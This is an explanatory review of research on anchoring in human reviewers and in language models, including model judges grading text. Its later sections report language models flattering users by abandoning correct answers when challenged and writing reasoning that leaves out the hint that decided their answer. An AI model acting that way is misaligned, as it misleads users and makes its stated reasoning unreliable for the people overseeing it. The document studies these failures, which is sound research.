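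The task also differed from ordinary practice. The radiologists had one image per animal and no clinical history, and the researchers had deliberately chosen images on which experts disagreed. Every finding started as "absent" with a likelihood of 0%, and about three quarters of the likelihood estimates stayed at 0%, so some of the recorded first judgments may be defaults that the radiologists left untouched.

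Deciding first made little difference for findings that needed immediate care. When the program flagged one, 67% of informed readers' answers and 65% of two-step readers' answers marked it as present. For other flagged findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. The radiologists may have examined the urgent findings carefully under either procedure. Fogliato and colleagues decided to make this comparison only after seeing their results.

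Informed readers also seem to have treated disagreement with the program as more of a warning. When they marked a finding that the program had not flagged, they said they would ask a colleague in 11% of cases, compared with 6% in the two-step group. For critical findings, the figures were 22% and 9%. These rates are uncertain because some radiologists never asked for a second opinion, but they suggest that deciding first may have a drawback. A reader who has already settled on an answer may no longer seek a second opinion when the program disagrees.

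The two-step group also liked the program less. They found it useful for 17% of the images, compared with 36% in the informed group, and were more likely to say that it didn't speed up their work. Yet both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished assessment takes mental effort, which could explain why the two-step group rated the program lower and rarely revised their assessments.

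### Predictions by online workers

Experiments with larger samples have mostly used lay people. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) had online workers predict whether defendants would break the terms of their pretrial release, and make similar predictions about loans. A program estimated the risk, and the researchers varied how and when the workers saw its estimates. According to *Who Goes First?*, recording a prediction before seeing the program's estimate led to marginal gains in accuracy. But people could not tell how accurate the program was in any of the conditions, or adjust their reliance on it to match its accuracy.

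Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) ran a similar experiment in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, asking online workers to estimate how likely offenders were to be arrested again. One group saw a program's estimate alongside the description of the offender, and the other saw it only after giving their own estimate. The two groups performed almost equally well. To the researchers' surprise, the workers who gave their own estimates first ended up closer to the program's estimates than those who saw them from the start.

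A simple account of anchoring predicts the opposite. One possible explanation is that a worker who has just written 30% and then sees 50% can't miss the disagreement, and may take the invitation to revise as a hint that they should, whereas a worker who sees everything at once can skim past the program's number. Skimming seems likely here because the median time per case was only 10 seconds.

The measured effect also depends on the kind of answer people give. The workers moved their percentages substantially towards the program's estimate but rarely changed their prediction of whether an offender would be arrested. A person who moves from 20% to 35% may still predict no arrest, so a count of changed verdicts would miss the movement. The veterinary radiologists' 70 revisions were also changes of verdict, and some radiologists may have shifted their view of a finding without changing whether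 they marked it as present.

Guo and colleagues later reanalysed the re-arrest data with their method for separating two sources of loss. It compares a person's score with three others:

- the score from always following whichever of the person and the program is better on average (the baseline);
- the score from always choosing the answer with the better expected result in each case (the benchmark);
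- the best score available to someone who follows the program exactly as often as the person does (the matched score).

The two losses are then

reliance loss = (benchmark − matched score) / (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (matched score − person's score) / (benchmark − baseline)

Suppose the baseline is 70, the benchmark 80, the matched score 78 and the person's actual score 71. The person lost two of the ten available points by following the program at the wrong rate, so the reliance loss is 2/10, or 0.2. They lost another seven by following it in the wrong cases, so the discrimination loss is 7/10, or 0.7.

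Guo and colleagues found that workers who decided first had a lower reliance loss, meaning they followed the program at closer to the right rate. Their discrimination loss was slightly higher, so they were no better at recognising when the program was the better guide. The improvement in reliance did not show in the raw scores because the baseline was slightly higher for the other group. This result is more favourable to two-step review than the one in the original paper. It also suggests that the procedure has a limit, since a reviewer who records a first answer learns that the program disagrees but not which of them is wrong.

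Two studies of how people respond to wrong advice are more encouraging. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested cognitive forcing functions, which are interface features that make people think before they accept an answer. These include asking people for a decision first, making them wait for the AI's answer, and making them request it. These features reduced over-reliance compared with showing the AI's answer with an explanation. However, people trusted the system less when they performed better with it. The benefit was also greatest for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so these features may do least for the reviewers who most need them.

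Agudo and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of AI Errors in a Human-in-the-Loop Process*, had people judge defendants in simulated criminal cases with support supposedly from an AI system. Incorrect support made their judgments less accurate, particularly when they received it before giving their own. This fits the veterinary results, in which two-step readers did somewhat better when the program was wrong. It also helps explain why overall accuracy often differs so little between the two procedures, since when a program is usually right, a two-step review can prevent few mistakes and reviewers may overlook many correct answers.

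### A trial in which the AI was always right

The largest reported benefit of deciding first comes from a trial with puzzles. In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) gave 130 people in the UK two well-known problems that tempt most people into a wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10. The other was the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant must decide whether to switch doors. Each problem had five possible answers.

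| Group | Number of people | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 50 | 33% |
| ChatGPT available from the start | 41 | 49% |
| Decided first: before help | 39 | 38% |
| Decided first: after help | 39 | 67% |

The 18-point advantage over people who had ChatGPT from the start was statistically significant, but its 95% interval runs from about 2 to 34 points. The group's first answers were about as good as those of people without help, so there is no sign that the group tried less hard because they knew help was coming.

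This trial can't show whether deciding first helps people resist a wrong answer, because ChatGPT's replies were always correct. Hussein Keke and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine over-reliance or AI errors. If the replies had been wrong, the same eagerness to use them might have lowered the scores. The first step was also optional. Participants skipped it only once, but they had only two short puzzles to solve. A reviewer with two hundred cases might skip it far more often.

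The group that had ChatGPT from the start also consulted it less than the group that decided first. People saw a reply only if they clicked on one of three prepared prompts. The 41 people who had ChatGPT from the start clicked 26 times in total, so at least 15 of them never saw a reply. The 39 people who decided first clicked 52 times. Much of the difference in scores may reflect how many people consulted ChatGPT rather than how they used its answers. Hussein Keke and colleagues think that the first attempt encouraged people to look, which is plausible, but that group also got a second attempt at each puzzle. A group that made two attempts without any help would have shown how much of the gain came from trying again.

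Hussein Keke and colleagues removed 17 people for inconsistent answers, such as saying they had used ChatGPT when they had not clicked on a prompt. Only people in the two groups with access to ChatGPT could be inconsistent in this way, so the exclusions may also have biased the results by making the groups less comparable.

The puzzle solvers were much more willing to revise their answers than the veterinary radiologists were. One likely reason is that anyone can check the answer to the bat-and-ball problem with simple arithmetic, whereas radiologists who see a flag on an X-ray must decide whether to trust the flag or their own reading. The radiologists also had years of training behind their first answers.

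### The first judgment as an anchor

A common objection to two-step review is that the recorded judgment becomes an anchor of its own.

Research on advice gives this objection some support. People typically move towards advice less than they should. The pooled experiments that found this measured the weight of advice, so participants had always recorded their own estimate first, and this two-step procedure may partly explain the low weights. But people also have other reasons to favour their own estimates. They know how they made them and often know little about how the adviser made theirs. Changing one's mind can also be unpleasant. *Who Goes First?* cites work by Kirkebøen and colleagues in which people who reversed a decision felt more regret, even though reversing led to better outcomes.

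In *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) asked participants to estimate the calories in various foods with the help of other people's estimates. Some could form their own estimates first, while others, called "blindfolded", could not. The blindfolded participants were more accurate because they weighed the other people's estimates without favouring a view of their own. They were also less confident, so they didn't recognise their advantage.

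This suggests that people who use several opinions may do well to suspend their own judgment. The blindfolded participants did well because the other people's combined estimates contained better information than one person's guess. This doesn't mean that a second pathologist should avoid looking at the slide, because a reviewer usually has one proposal to check and has to examine the case to add anything to it.

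Researchers can also test the objection directly. If a first judgment acts as an anchor, people who correct a mistaken one should still end up closer to it than if they had never made it. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* describes a randomised trial of this with 108 computer science researchers. Reviewers at scientific conferences often score a paper, read the authors' reply and can then revise their score, but few do. At one large conference in 2016, about 10% of reviews changed in score. That could mean that reviewers cling to their first scores, or that the replies were weak.

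The trial used an invented paper whose main result appeared in an animated graph. Half the participants saw the animation, and the others saw only its first frame, which made the result look much weaker. After the second group had scored the paper, the experimenter pretended to discover a technical fault, showed them the full animation and let them revise their scores. Because the fault had nothing to do with the authors, participants had no reason to keep holding it against the paper.

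| | First score (frozen graph) | Revised score | Score from reviewers who saw the animation at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (out of 10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| Strength of the evaluation (out of 4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

The revised scores did not differ significantly from those of reviewers who had seen the animation from the start. On average, the revision closed about three quarters of the gap in the overall score and all of the gap in the score for the paper's evaluation. The trial thus found no evidence that reviewers anchor on their own first scores.

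However, it doesn't rule out such an effect. If there is no anchoring, a randomly chosen score from the animation group should beat a randomly chosen revised score half the time, counting ties as half a win. For the overall score, this figure fell from 59% before the revision to 50% after it (95% interval 40% to 61%). Because the interval includes 59%, revising may have closed none of the gap in overall scores. The evidence on the evaluation score is better, because the figure fell from 64% to 49% and the upper end of its interval was 59%. Reviewers who were unsure of themselves also seemed to stay closer to their low first scores, but each group had only 13 such people.

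A corrected graph is also easier to accept than a colleague's disagreement, because a reviewer can blame the original graph and raise the score without admitting a mistake. The trial is therefore better evidence of how people use new facts than of how they respond to another opinion. The paper mentions an earlier experiment on opinions, in which 47% of reviewers changed their scores after seeing scores from fictitious colleagues. So people don't always treat a recorded score as final, but that figure doesn't show whether they changed their scores enough.

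These results suggest that a first judgment does not always act as a strong anchor. The radiologists barely moved from theirs, but the online workers who decided first moved further towards the program than theory predicted, and the peer reviewers corrected theirs almost completely. Whether people revise a judgment may depend more on how much they trust it and how convincing the new information is than on having recorded it.

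### Pull that remains after a first estimate

A proposal can still unduly influence reviewers who have already recorded an estimate. In *On the Inability to Ignore Useless Advice*, Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2017) ran four experiments in which people gave an estimate, saw advice and could then revise their estimate. Participants moved towards the advice even when they had been told it was useless. This held after the researchers allowed for any deliberate use of the advice, so the movement was anchoring in the strict sense.

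This finding is compatible with people discounting good advice. If people move a certain amount whatever the quality of the advice, they will move too far towards worthless proposals and can still move too little towards excellent ones. Recording a first estimate doesn't prevent either error.

Deciding first may still keep a proposed answer from changing how reviewers see the evidence. Koehler and Beauregard (2006), in *Illusion of Confirmation from Exposure to Another's Hypothesis*, compared people who saw someone else's hypothesis before assessing the evidence with people who saw it afterwards. Those who saw the hypothesis first found it better supported. This fits the memory account of anchoring. For example, a pathologist who examines the whole slide before a colleague suggests melanoma already has both irregular and normal cells in mind.

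If both findings hold for professional reviewers, a two-step review would make them less likely to adopt the proposer's interpretation of the case, but their estimates would still move somewhat towards the proposed number. The review would therefore help more with diagnoses and other judgments that depend on what people notice than with estimates on a scale. No experiment described here compares the two kinds of judgment directly.

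### When deciding first improves accuracy

If a two-step review mainly makes people give less weight to a proposal, its effect on accuracy depends on how good the proposal is. Suppose reviewers give the proposal a weight of 0.7 in an informed review and 0.3 in a two-step review. The table shows the error variance of their final estimates, again assuming independent errors and an error variance of 1 for a reviewer working alone.

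| Proposer's error variance | Lowest possible error variance | Informed review (weight 0.7) | Two-step review (weight 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 2.05 | 0.85 |

The two procedures are equally accurate when the proposer is as good as the reviewer, because the informed reviewer loses as much accuracy by leaning too much on the proposal as the two-step reviewer does by leaning on it too little. Deciding first prevents most of the damage from a poor proposer but doubles the error variance when the proposer is very good. The weights are invented, but the pattern would explain why experiments with fairly accurate AI systems find little difference in overall accuracy, while those that focus on wrong answers find an advantage for deciding first.

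This calculation assumes that informed reviewers still form their own view, but they may not. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (2023) models a person and an algorithm that each rank a set of items, to find when the two together do better than the algorithm alone. In this model, if the person sees the algorithm's ranking first and takes it as the truth, the pair is always less accurate than the algorithm alone, however accurate either of them is.

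Suppose a program's estimate has an error variance of 1, and a reviewer starts from that estimate and makes small random changes with a variance of 0.2. The final estimate has an error variance of 1.2, because the reviewer has added error but no information about the case. Real reviewers are rarely this dependent, and the paper notes that its result requires a person who essentially ignores everything else they know. With weaker anchoring, beating the algorithm is difficult but not always impossible. A two-step review requires reviewers to use their own knowledge of the case at least once.

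An organisation can use that first judgment even if the reviewer later abandons it. Suppose again that the pathologist records 40, sees 60 and revises to 50. If the hospital wants to give the two opinions equal weight, 50 is the right answer. But if it treats the 50 as a second opinion and averages it with the 60, it gets 55, which gives the proposal three quarters of the weight. Averaging the 40 with the 60 avoids counting the proposal twice, but the hospital can do this only if it kept the 40.

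## Do language models defer to an answer in the prompt?

A language model that receives the case and the proposed answer in the same prompt has no first judgment to compare with the proposal, unlike a person in a two-step review. The model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and computes the probability of each possible next token from all the text before it. That text includes the proposal, so the proposal can change the probability of every answer the model might give.

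Suppose a model has to estimate the percentage of tumour cells from a written description of a slide. Without a proposed answer, it would have a 50% chance of answering 40, a 30% chance of answering 60, and a 20% chance of answering something else. If proposing 60 doubles the weight of that answer and leaves the other weights unchanged, the probabilities become about 38% for 40, 46% for 60 and 15% for something else, so 60 is now the most likely answer.

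A language model needs some sensitivity to its prompt to answer questions about, for example, a patient's notes. In ordinary writing, a number just before a question is usually related to the answer, so a model trained on such writing will probably learn to use it.

Later training can also make a model more likely to agree with an answer in the prompt. Developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers and train the model to produce answers that people rate highly. If people like to hear that they are right, this training rewards sycophancy.

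How far a model should shift its answer depends on what the prompt contains. It should give no weight to a random number, but some to the opinion of a user who is likely to know the answer, and some to a hint presented as information, such as a note that gives the figure from a reference book.

### Irrelevant numbers

*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, by Yiming Huang and colleagues, tested 11 models on 100 questions. Sixty questions followed the usual experiment in people, so the model first classified the answer as higher or lower than a given number, then gave its own answer. The other 40 began with an unrelated sentence, such as one about a slot machine stopping on 114 before a question about the weight of a pelican. The table shows how often some of the models met the researchers' criteria for anchoring.

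| Model | Higher-or-lower questions | Questions after an unrelated number | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43% | 35% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38% | 29% | 35% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 20% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 13% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 32% | 15% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning) | 33% | 5% | 22% |

The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, had the highest overall anchoring rate, 61%. The two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, had the lowest, but the difference between them and GPT-4o was small. On the 60 higher-or-lower questions, DeepSeek-R1 showed anchoring on 19, Qwen3 on 20 and GPT-4o on 22. The researchers drew fewer samples from Qwen3 on these questions (30 instead of 100), which makes a real effect harder to detect.

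The figures for unrelated numbers need more caution because they include changes in either direction. A question met the criteria if the unrelated sentence changed the model's answers by more than 20% on average and the change was statistically significant. If the estimate of a pelican's weight falls from 8 kg to 5 kg after the sentence about 114, the question could meet the criteria even though the estimate moved away from 114.

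Jhang measured how far models' answers moved towards a number that the prompt attributed to an unrelated random-number generator. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, had an anchoring index of about 0.95, so its answers to the two random numbers were almost as far apart as the numbers themselves. The index was only 0.04 for gpt-oss-120B, and it was also small for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, the index fell to 0.34 for Qwen3-8B but rose to 0.20 for gpt-oss-120B.

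The same model, gpt-oss-120B, repeated the anchor almost exactly when asked about invented quantities. Jhang's questions were about real facts, many of which the model had probably learned.

### Size, reasoning and confidence

Researchers disagree about whether stronger models resist anchors better. Huang and colleagues found that they do. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, simulated price negotiations in which the selling model was told to exploit anchoring. The models were susceptible to anchoring, but reasoning models were less so. *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* reports a separate pricing test in which the anchoring index was 13% for GPT-4o and 6% for GPT-4.5, while the other models gave the same answer whatever the anchor.

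According to Jhang's summary, Lou and Sun (2026) found instead that anchoring persisted in the stronger GPT models, even when the prompt included instructions to reason step by step or to ignore the anchor.

These results may be compatible, because the anchors differed. Lou and Sun's hints included facts and expert opinions, according to Huang and colleagues. A stronger model might be better at recognising evidence, and so follow an expert's opinion but ignore a slot machine. AnchorBench, a set of tests that Borjigin and colleagues published in 2026, separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones, which is the comparison needed to test this. The models Lou and Sun tested also matter. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o are not reasoning models, and asking them to reason step by step doesn't show how a model trained to reason would behave.

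Stronger models may also do better because they know more of the answers. In a practice round, Jhang found that GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash knew too many of the answers for a fair test of anchoring, so Jhang dropped both models' anchoring results from the formal tests. Yet 30 of the 50 questions in the main experiment came from Huang and colleagues, who had tried to choose questions that 2025 models couldn't answer from memory. A newer model could therefore appear to have overcome anchoring on these questions when it has only learned the facts.

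Knowledge does not fully explain why models resist anchors. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) describes an earlier study by Owusu and Feldman in which models resisted anchors when they were confidently wrong, while models with low confidence remained susceptible even when they were accurate.

A simple calculation shows why a model's confidence would matter. Suppose that proposing an answer doubles its odds. A model that initially gives its own answer a probability of 95% and the proposed answer 5% would still give its own answer about 90% after seeing the proposal. If the initial split were 55% to 45%, the model's own answer would fall to about 38%, making the proposed answer more likely. The calculation is the same whichever answer is right, so a confident model would resist a proposal that corrects its mistake as firmly as one that introduces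 a mistake.

### A user's opinion

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provided much of the early evidence that models favour a user's view. When a user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, in Llama 2. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when a user said its correct answer didn't seem right and asked if it was sure.

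In the human ratings used in training, agreement with the user's stated beliefs was among the features that best predicted which of two answers people preferred. This supports the idea that training on approval encourages sycophancy, although other parts of training may also contribute.

A change of answer after a challenge can also be an improvement. In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) challenged the answers that versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini gave to questions in mathematics and medicine. The models changed their answers in about 58% of cases, going from wrong to right in 43.5% of all cases and from right to wrong in 14.7%. Because these are shares of all cases, they don't show how often a model that started with a right answer abandoned it.

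That rate is needed to predict the effect on accuracy:

change in accuracy = (share wrong at first × rate of correction) − (share right at first × rate of abandonment)

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and a user then challenges every answer, proposing the right answer when the model is wrong and a wrong one when it is right. If the model corrects half of its 30 mistakes and abandons a fifth of its 70 right answers, it gains 15 right answers and loses 14. Accuracy rises by one percentage point, although 29 answers have changed. Reporting only the 14 lost answers would make the model look much worse than reporting only the net change.

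Challenging a model's answer can also make it adopt a suggestion it had at first resisted. *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (2026) studied how a suggested price affects the prices Claude and ChatGPT recommend. The largest effect came from asking "Are you sure?" after the recommendation. Claude often replaced its own price with the suggested one, even when the suggestion was implausible. ChatGPT revised its prices more cautiously.

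The question "Are you sure?" contains no facts about the product. A model might reasonably treat it as a sign that the user has seen a problem, which would justify checking the calculation but not adopting an implausible price. An organisation that tests a model reviewer with a single question could miss this behaviour, because the model's first recommendation may look independent of the suggestion.

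However, models don't treat every suggestion alike. Jhang described people facing everyday decisions between two options and asked six model configurations how likely it was that one option was better for the person. In some prompts, an independent adviser who had reviewed the person's circumstances recommended an option. In others, one option carried a label such as "default" that, according to the prompt, had been assigned at random.

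Changing which option the adviser recommended moved the probability by more than five percentage points in every configuration, while several of the random labels had small effects. The models seem to have distinguished a considered recommendation from an arbitrary label. But these decisions have no known right answer, so the experiment can't show whether the models gave the adviser's recommendation the correct weight.

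### Hints missing from the explanation

A model's stated reasoning may not reveal that a cue in the prompt influenced its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) added cues to multiple-choice prompts for GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, a user suggested an answer, and in another, the correct answer to every worked example was option A. Cues towards wrong answers reduced accuracy by as much as 36%. Of the 426 explanations the researchers reviewed that supported an answer favoured by a cue, only one mentioned the cue.

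Reasoning models write much longer explanations, but these can also leave out what influenced the answer. In Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 questions with and without a hint. The hints took six forms, including a user's opinion and an answer placed in the question's metadata. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning acknowledged the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1's did 39% of the time.

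Those percentages measure how often the models acknowledged a hint, not how often a hint changed their answer. A model may even have been right to rely as much as it did on a hint it didn't acknowledge. The experiment shows that a model's review can read like an independent assessment even when the proposed answer decided the outcome. Both models date from early 2025, so the rates may not hold for newer ones.

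Huang and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning mentioned the anchor less often on questions where anchoring was mild. They suggest that other information in the reasoning dilutes the anchor's effect. That could be true, but if models often leave out a hint that changed their answer, counting mentions is a poor way to measure how much an anchor influenced the reasoning.

A hint can also make a reviewer's work look better than it is. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) examines prompts that give a model a number when asking it to find errors in a passage. The test passages are four sentences long, and those in the initial sample had three to seven errors each. If a passage has five errors and the prompt gives that number, a model that lists five errors gets a perfect score for the count, even if three of them are imaginary and it has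 missed three real ones. An evaluator would have to compare the listed errors with the real ones to notice the mistakes.

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that seven of eight model judges gave lower scores when the prompt included numbers from earlier grading.

### What happens inside the model

Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, measured how much the anchor in a prompt contributes to the probability of each answer. The study divided prompts like the wheel-of-fortune question into four fields: the scene, the higher-or-lower question, the request for an estimate, and the anchor. It then calculated the log-probability of every answer from 0% to 100% with each possible combination of fields. The anchor's contribution, called its Banzhaf value, is the average effect of adding it to the eight combinations of the other three fields:

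Banzhaf value of the anchor = (1/8) × Σ [log P(answer | fields in S, plus anchor) − log P(answer | fields in S)]

Here S stands for each combination in turn. A value of 0.69 corresponds to doubling the answer's probability.

The study covered six small models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B. Most shifts in their estimates were toward the anchor, but the size of the shifts varied greatly. The anchor's average contribution did not always change in the same direction as the estimate. Gemma-2B, Phi-2 and Llama-2-7B ranked highest on a score that combined both kinds of evidence.

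The mismatch may come partly from how the anchor's contribution was measured. Valencia-Clavijo averaged it over all 101 possible answers. An anchor of 65 that pulls the estimate upwards should make answers near 65 more likely and others less likely, so the average could rise or fall. Removing the anchor also leaves an incomplete sentence, in which the wheel "landed on" no number, and some of the measured contribution may come from completing the sentence.

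Activation patching tests causes more directly because it changes values inside the model. Researchers run the model on two prompts, copy some internal values from one run into the other, and measure how the answer changes. Huang and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten questions that had shown anchoring. The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" affected the answer mainly through the early layers, the first stages of the model's computation. The anchor and these two words mattered no more than the ordinary words naming the question's subject.

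Owusu and colleagues traced the effect in more detail in June 2026. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine options, including the correct answer, a low anchor and a high anchor. In one question, these were 27, 15 and 49 days. The anchor appeared in a sentence about a slot machine. In a matched control prompt, a string of Xs replaced the number.

They then measured the gap between the model's internal score for the correct option and its score for the anchor's option. A smaller gap means that the anchor competes more strongly with the correct answer. To find which connections carried the effect, they ran the control prompt, kept a selected set of connections as they were, and replaced everything else with values from the anchored run. The share of the effect that the selected set accounts for is

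(gap with the set kept − gap in the anchored run) / (gap in the control run − gap in the anchored run)

For example, if the anchor reduces the gap from 3 to 1, and keeping a set of connections at their control values brings it back to 2.8, that set accounts for 1.8/2, or 90%, of the reduction.

The researchers repeated this with sets of different sizes. The recovery scores below summarise the results. A score near 1 means that even small sets restored most of the gap. Shifts are fractions of the range covered by the answer options, and a negative shift means a downward one.

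| Model | Shift after low anchor | Shift after high anchor | Recovery score, low anchor | Recovery score, high anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.11 | +0.13 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −0.14 | +0.20 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.04 | +0.04 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −0.06 | +0.02 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Selecting whole components instead of connections gave much lower scores, between 0.36 and 0.71. The effect therefore seems to depend on how information passes between parts of the model, and there may be no single component that a developer could remove to stop the anchoring.

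Within each model, low and high anchors acted through closely related connections. The connections that mattered most differed between the base versions and the Instruct versions, which were further trained to follow instructions. This training increased the shift after both low and high anchors in Qwen, but in Llama it increased the shift after a low anchor and reduced the shift after a high one.

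The important connections were in Llama's early layers and Qwen's middle to late layers. The Llama result is consistent with the findings of Huang and colleagues, who patched a Llama model and concluded that anchoring is shallow. The Qwen result suggests that their conclusion doesn't apply to language models in general.

Simple repetition may explain part of what Owusu and colleagues traced. The anchor was always one of the nine options, so a prompt that mentioned 49 contained that number twice, which alone could raise that option's score. A control prompt with a number that isn't among the options would help rule this out. Their measure also correlated unevenly with the models' overall estimates. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with high anchors, the correlation was only 0.18.

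The anchors in these experiments were irrelevant numbers and no user expressed an opinion, so the experiments can't show how a model handles a colleague's diagnosis. They also don't offer an immediate remedy, because restoring the connections required values from a run without the anchor, and that run already gives the model's blind answer.

### Similar behaviour, different causes

Some models' results look very similar to people's. GPT-4o-mini's average anchoring index on the higher-or-lower questions was 0.475, within the range of 0.4 to 0.6 that Huang and colleagues give for people. But here too, different behaviour can produce the same average. A model that repeats the anchor on half of the questions and gives a learned answer on the rest has the same average index as a person who always moves halfway to the anchor.

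gpt-oss-120B comes close to this all-or-nothing pattern. As *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* points out, people rely partly on an anchor when they have partial knowledge, and this model showed no such middle range. Naming the experiment in the prompt did not reduce its anchoring on invented quantities.

A model might also reproduce human anchoring because it has learned from human writing, which includes descriptions of the famous experiments and probably many anchored estimates. Valencia-Clavijo left the original question about African countries out of the model rankings for this reason. Changing the questions makes it less likely that a model has memorised a particular result, but it can't remove the general pattern of anchoring from the training data.

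One explanation of human anchoring is insufficient adjustment, in which people start from the anchor and stop adjusting too soon. This can't apply literally to the multiple-choice experiment. The models computed a single-letter answer in a fixed number of layers, so they couldn't stop early, yet the anchor still affected their answers. A model that writes out its reasoning could do something more like adjustment, but its written steps may leave out what actually changed the answer.

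A method that reduces anchoring in people may do nothing for a model. Huang and colleagues tested several methods on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Asking for careful thought slightly increased the share of questions with anchoring, from 35% to 37% in Llama and from 40% to 43% in Qwen. Giving the model another turn to improve its answer raised Qwen's share to 48%. The best method had the model set out a standard for judging the question before it answered. This cut Llama's share to 25% but left Qwen's at 41%, because Qwen anchored less on the higher-or-lower questions but was affected more by unrelated numbers.

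## Are language models that grade work swayed by earlier verdicts?

Companies use model judges to decide whether a text is good enough to use. If the text fails, a person or another model revises it, and the judge grades the new version. The software may leave the old score in the judge's prompt, where it can anchor the new one.

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, by Ante Kapetanovic and colleagues, tested whether earlier verdicts sway eight models. The models graded 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The texts were five summaries, five code reviews, five pieces of creative writing and five answers to factual questions, all written by GPT-5.2 to a competent but unexceptional standard. Some prompts contained no history, some contained a note that the text was a revision, and some also gave an attempt number and an earlier score.

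The prompt presented the earlier score as genuine, but it was a random number below 3.99, unrelated to the text. Each model graded each text 100 times with each kind of prompt, at each of four settings that control how much its answers vary. Of the 192,000 gradings, 185,271 were valid. The table compares prompts that gave an earlier score with prompts that had no history.

| Model | Change in average score | 95% interval | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
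|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to +0.038 | +4.2 |

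Seven of the eight models gave lower scores, though two of them lowered theirs only slightly. Larger models were not reliably less affected. The smallest Llama model changed its scores much more than the other two Llama models did, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the newest of the eight, changed its scores the most. Its wide interval shows that its reaction varied a lot between texts. The two increases in pass rate could easily be due to chance.

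A small change in score can greatly change the pass rate when scores are near the pass mark. Qwen's average score fell slightly less than DeepSeek's, but its pass rate fell twice as much. If Claude's average drop applied to a text it would pass 60% of the time with no history, Claude would pass that text only about 38% of the time after a failed attempt.

The effect also depended on the kind of text, with scores falling by about 0.3 points for summaries, creative writing and factual answers, but by only 0.05 for code reviews. When a model's average score without any history was between 3 and 4.5, the earlier score still lowered it by 0.23 points on average, so the drop was not just a result of scores near the top of the scale having little room to rise.

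These texts have no correct score, so the experiment can't show that the lower grades were less accurate. A judge that treated the earlier score as genuine also had some reason to lower its own, but only slightly, because the earlier score was for a previous version of the text.

### Does the size of the earlier score matter?

GPT-4.1 gave one piece of creative writing a lower grade when it was shown an earlier score, but a 1.0 did not lower the grade more than a 3.9 did. A judge that used the earlier score as evidence would have lowered its grade more after the 1.0. GPT-4.1's average grade was 5.00 with no history, 4.80 with the revision note and 4.36 with an earlier score. Kapetanovic and colleagues also looked at the probability that GPT-4.1 assigned to the first digit of its grade. With no history, it assigned 93% to a 5 and 7% to a 4. With an earlier score, it assigned almost 100% to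 a 4, whether that score was 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9.

The researchers call this pattern threshold-like, because the presence of the history mattered much more than the score in it. One possible reason is that all four scores were below the pass mark, so each implied that the previous version had failed. They could test this with earlier scores above 4, but they used only failing scores because texts that pass don't come back for revision.

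The threshold pattern isn't general, even for GPT-4.1. When it graded a summary, the size of the earlier score mattered a lot, and its grade rose by 0.27 points for each extra point in that score. Its grades averaged 4.25 with no history and 3.82 with an earlier score, so this slope implies a grade of about 3.4 after an earlier 1.0 and 4.2 after an earlier 3.9, which means a 3.9 would have had almost no effect. Among the Llama models, only the smallest showed something like the threshold pattern.

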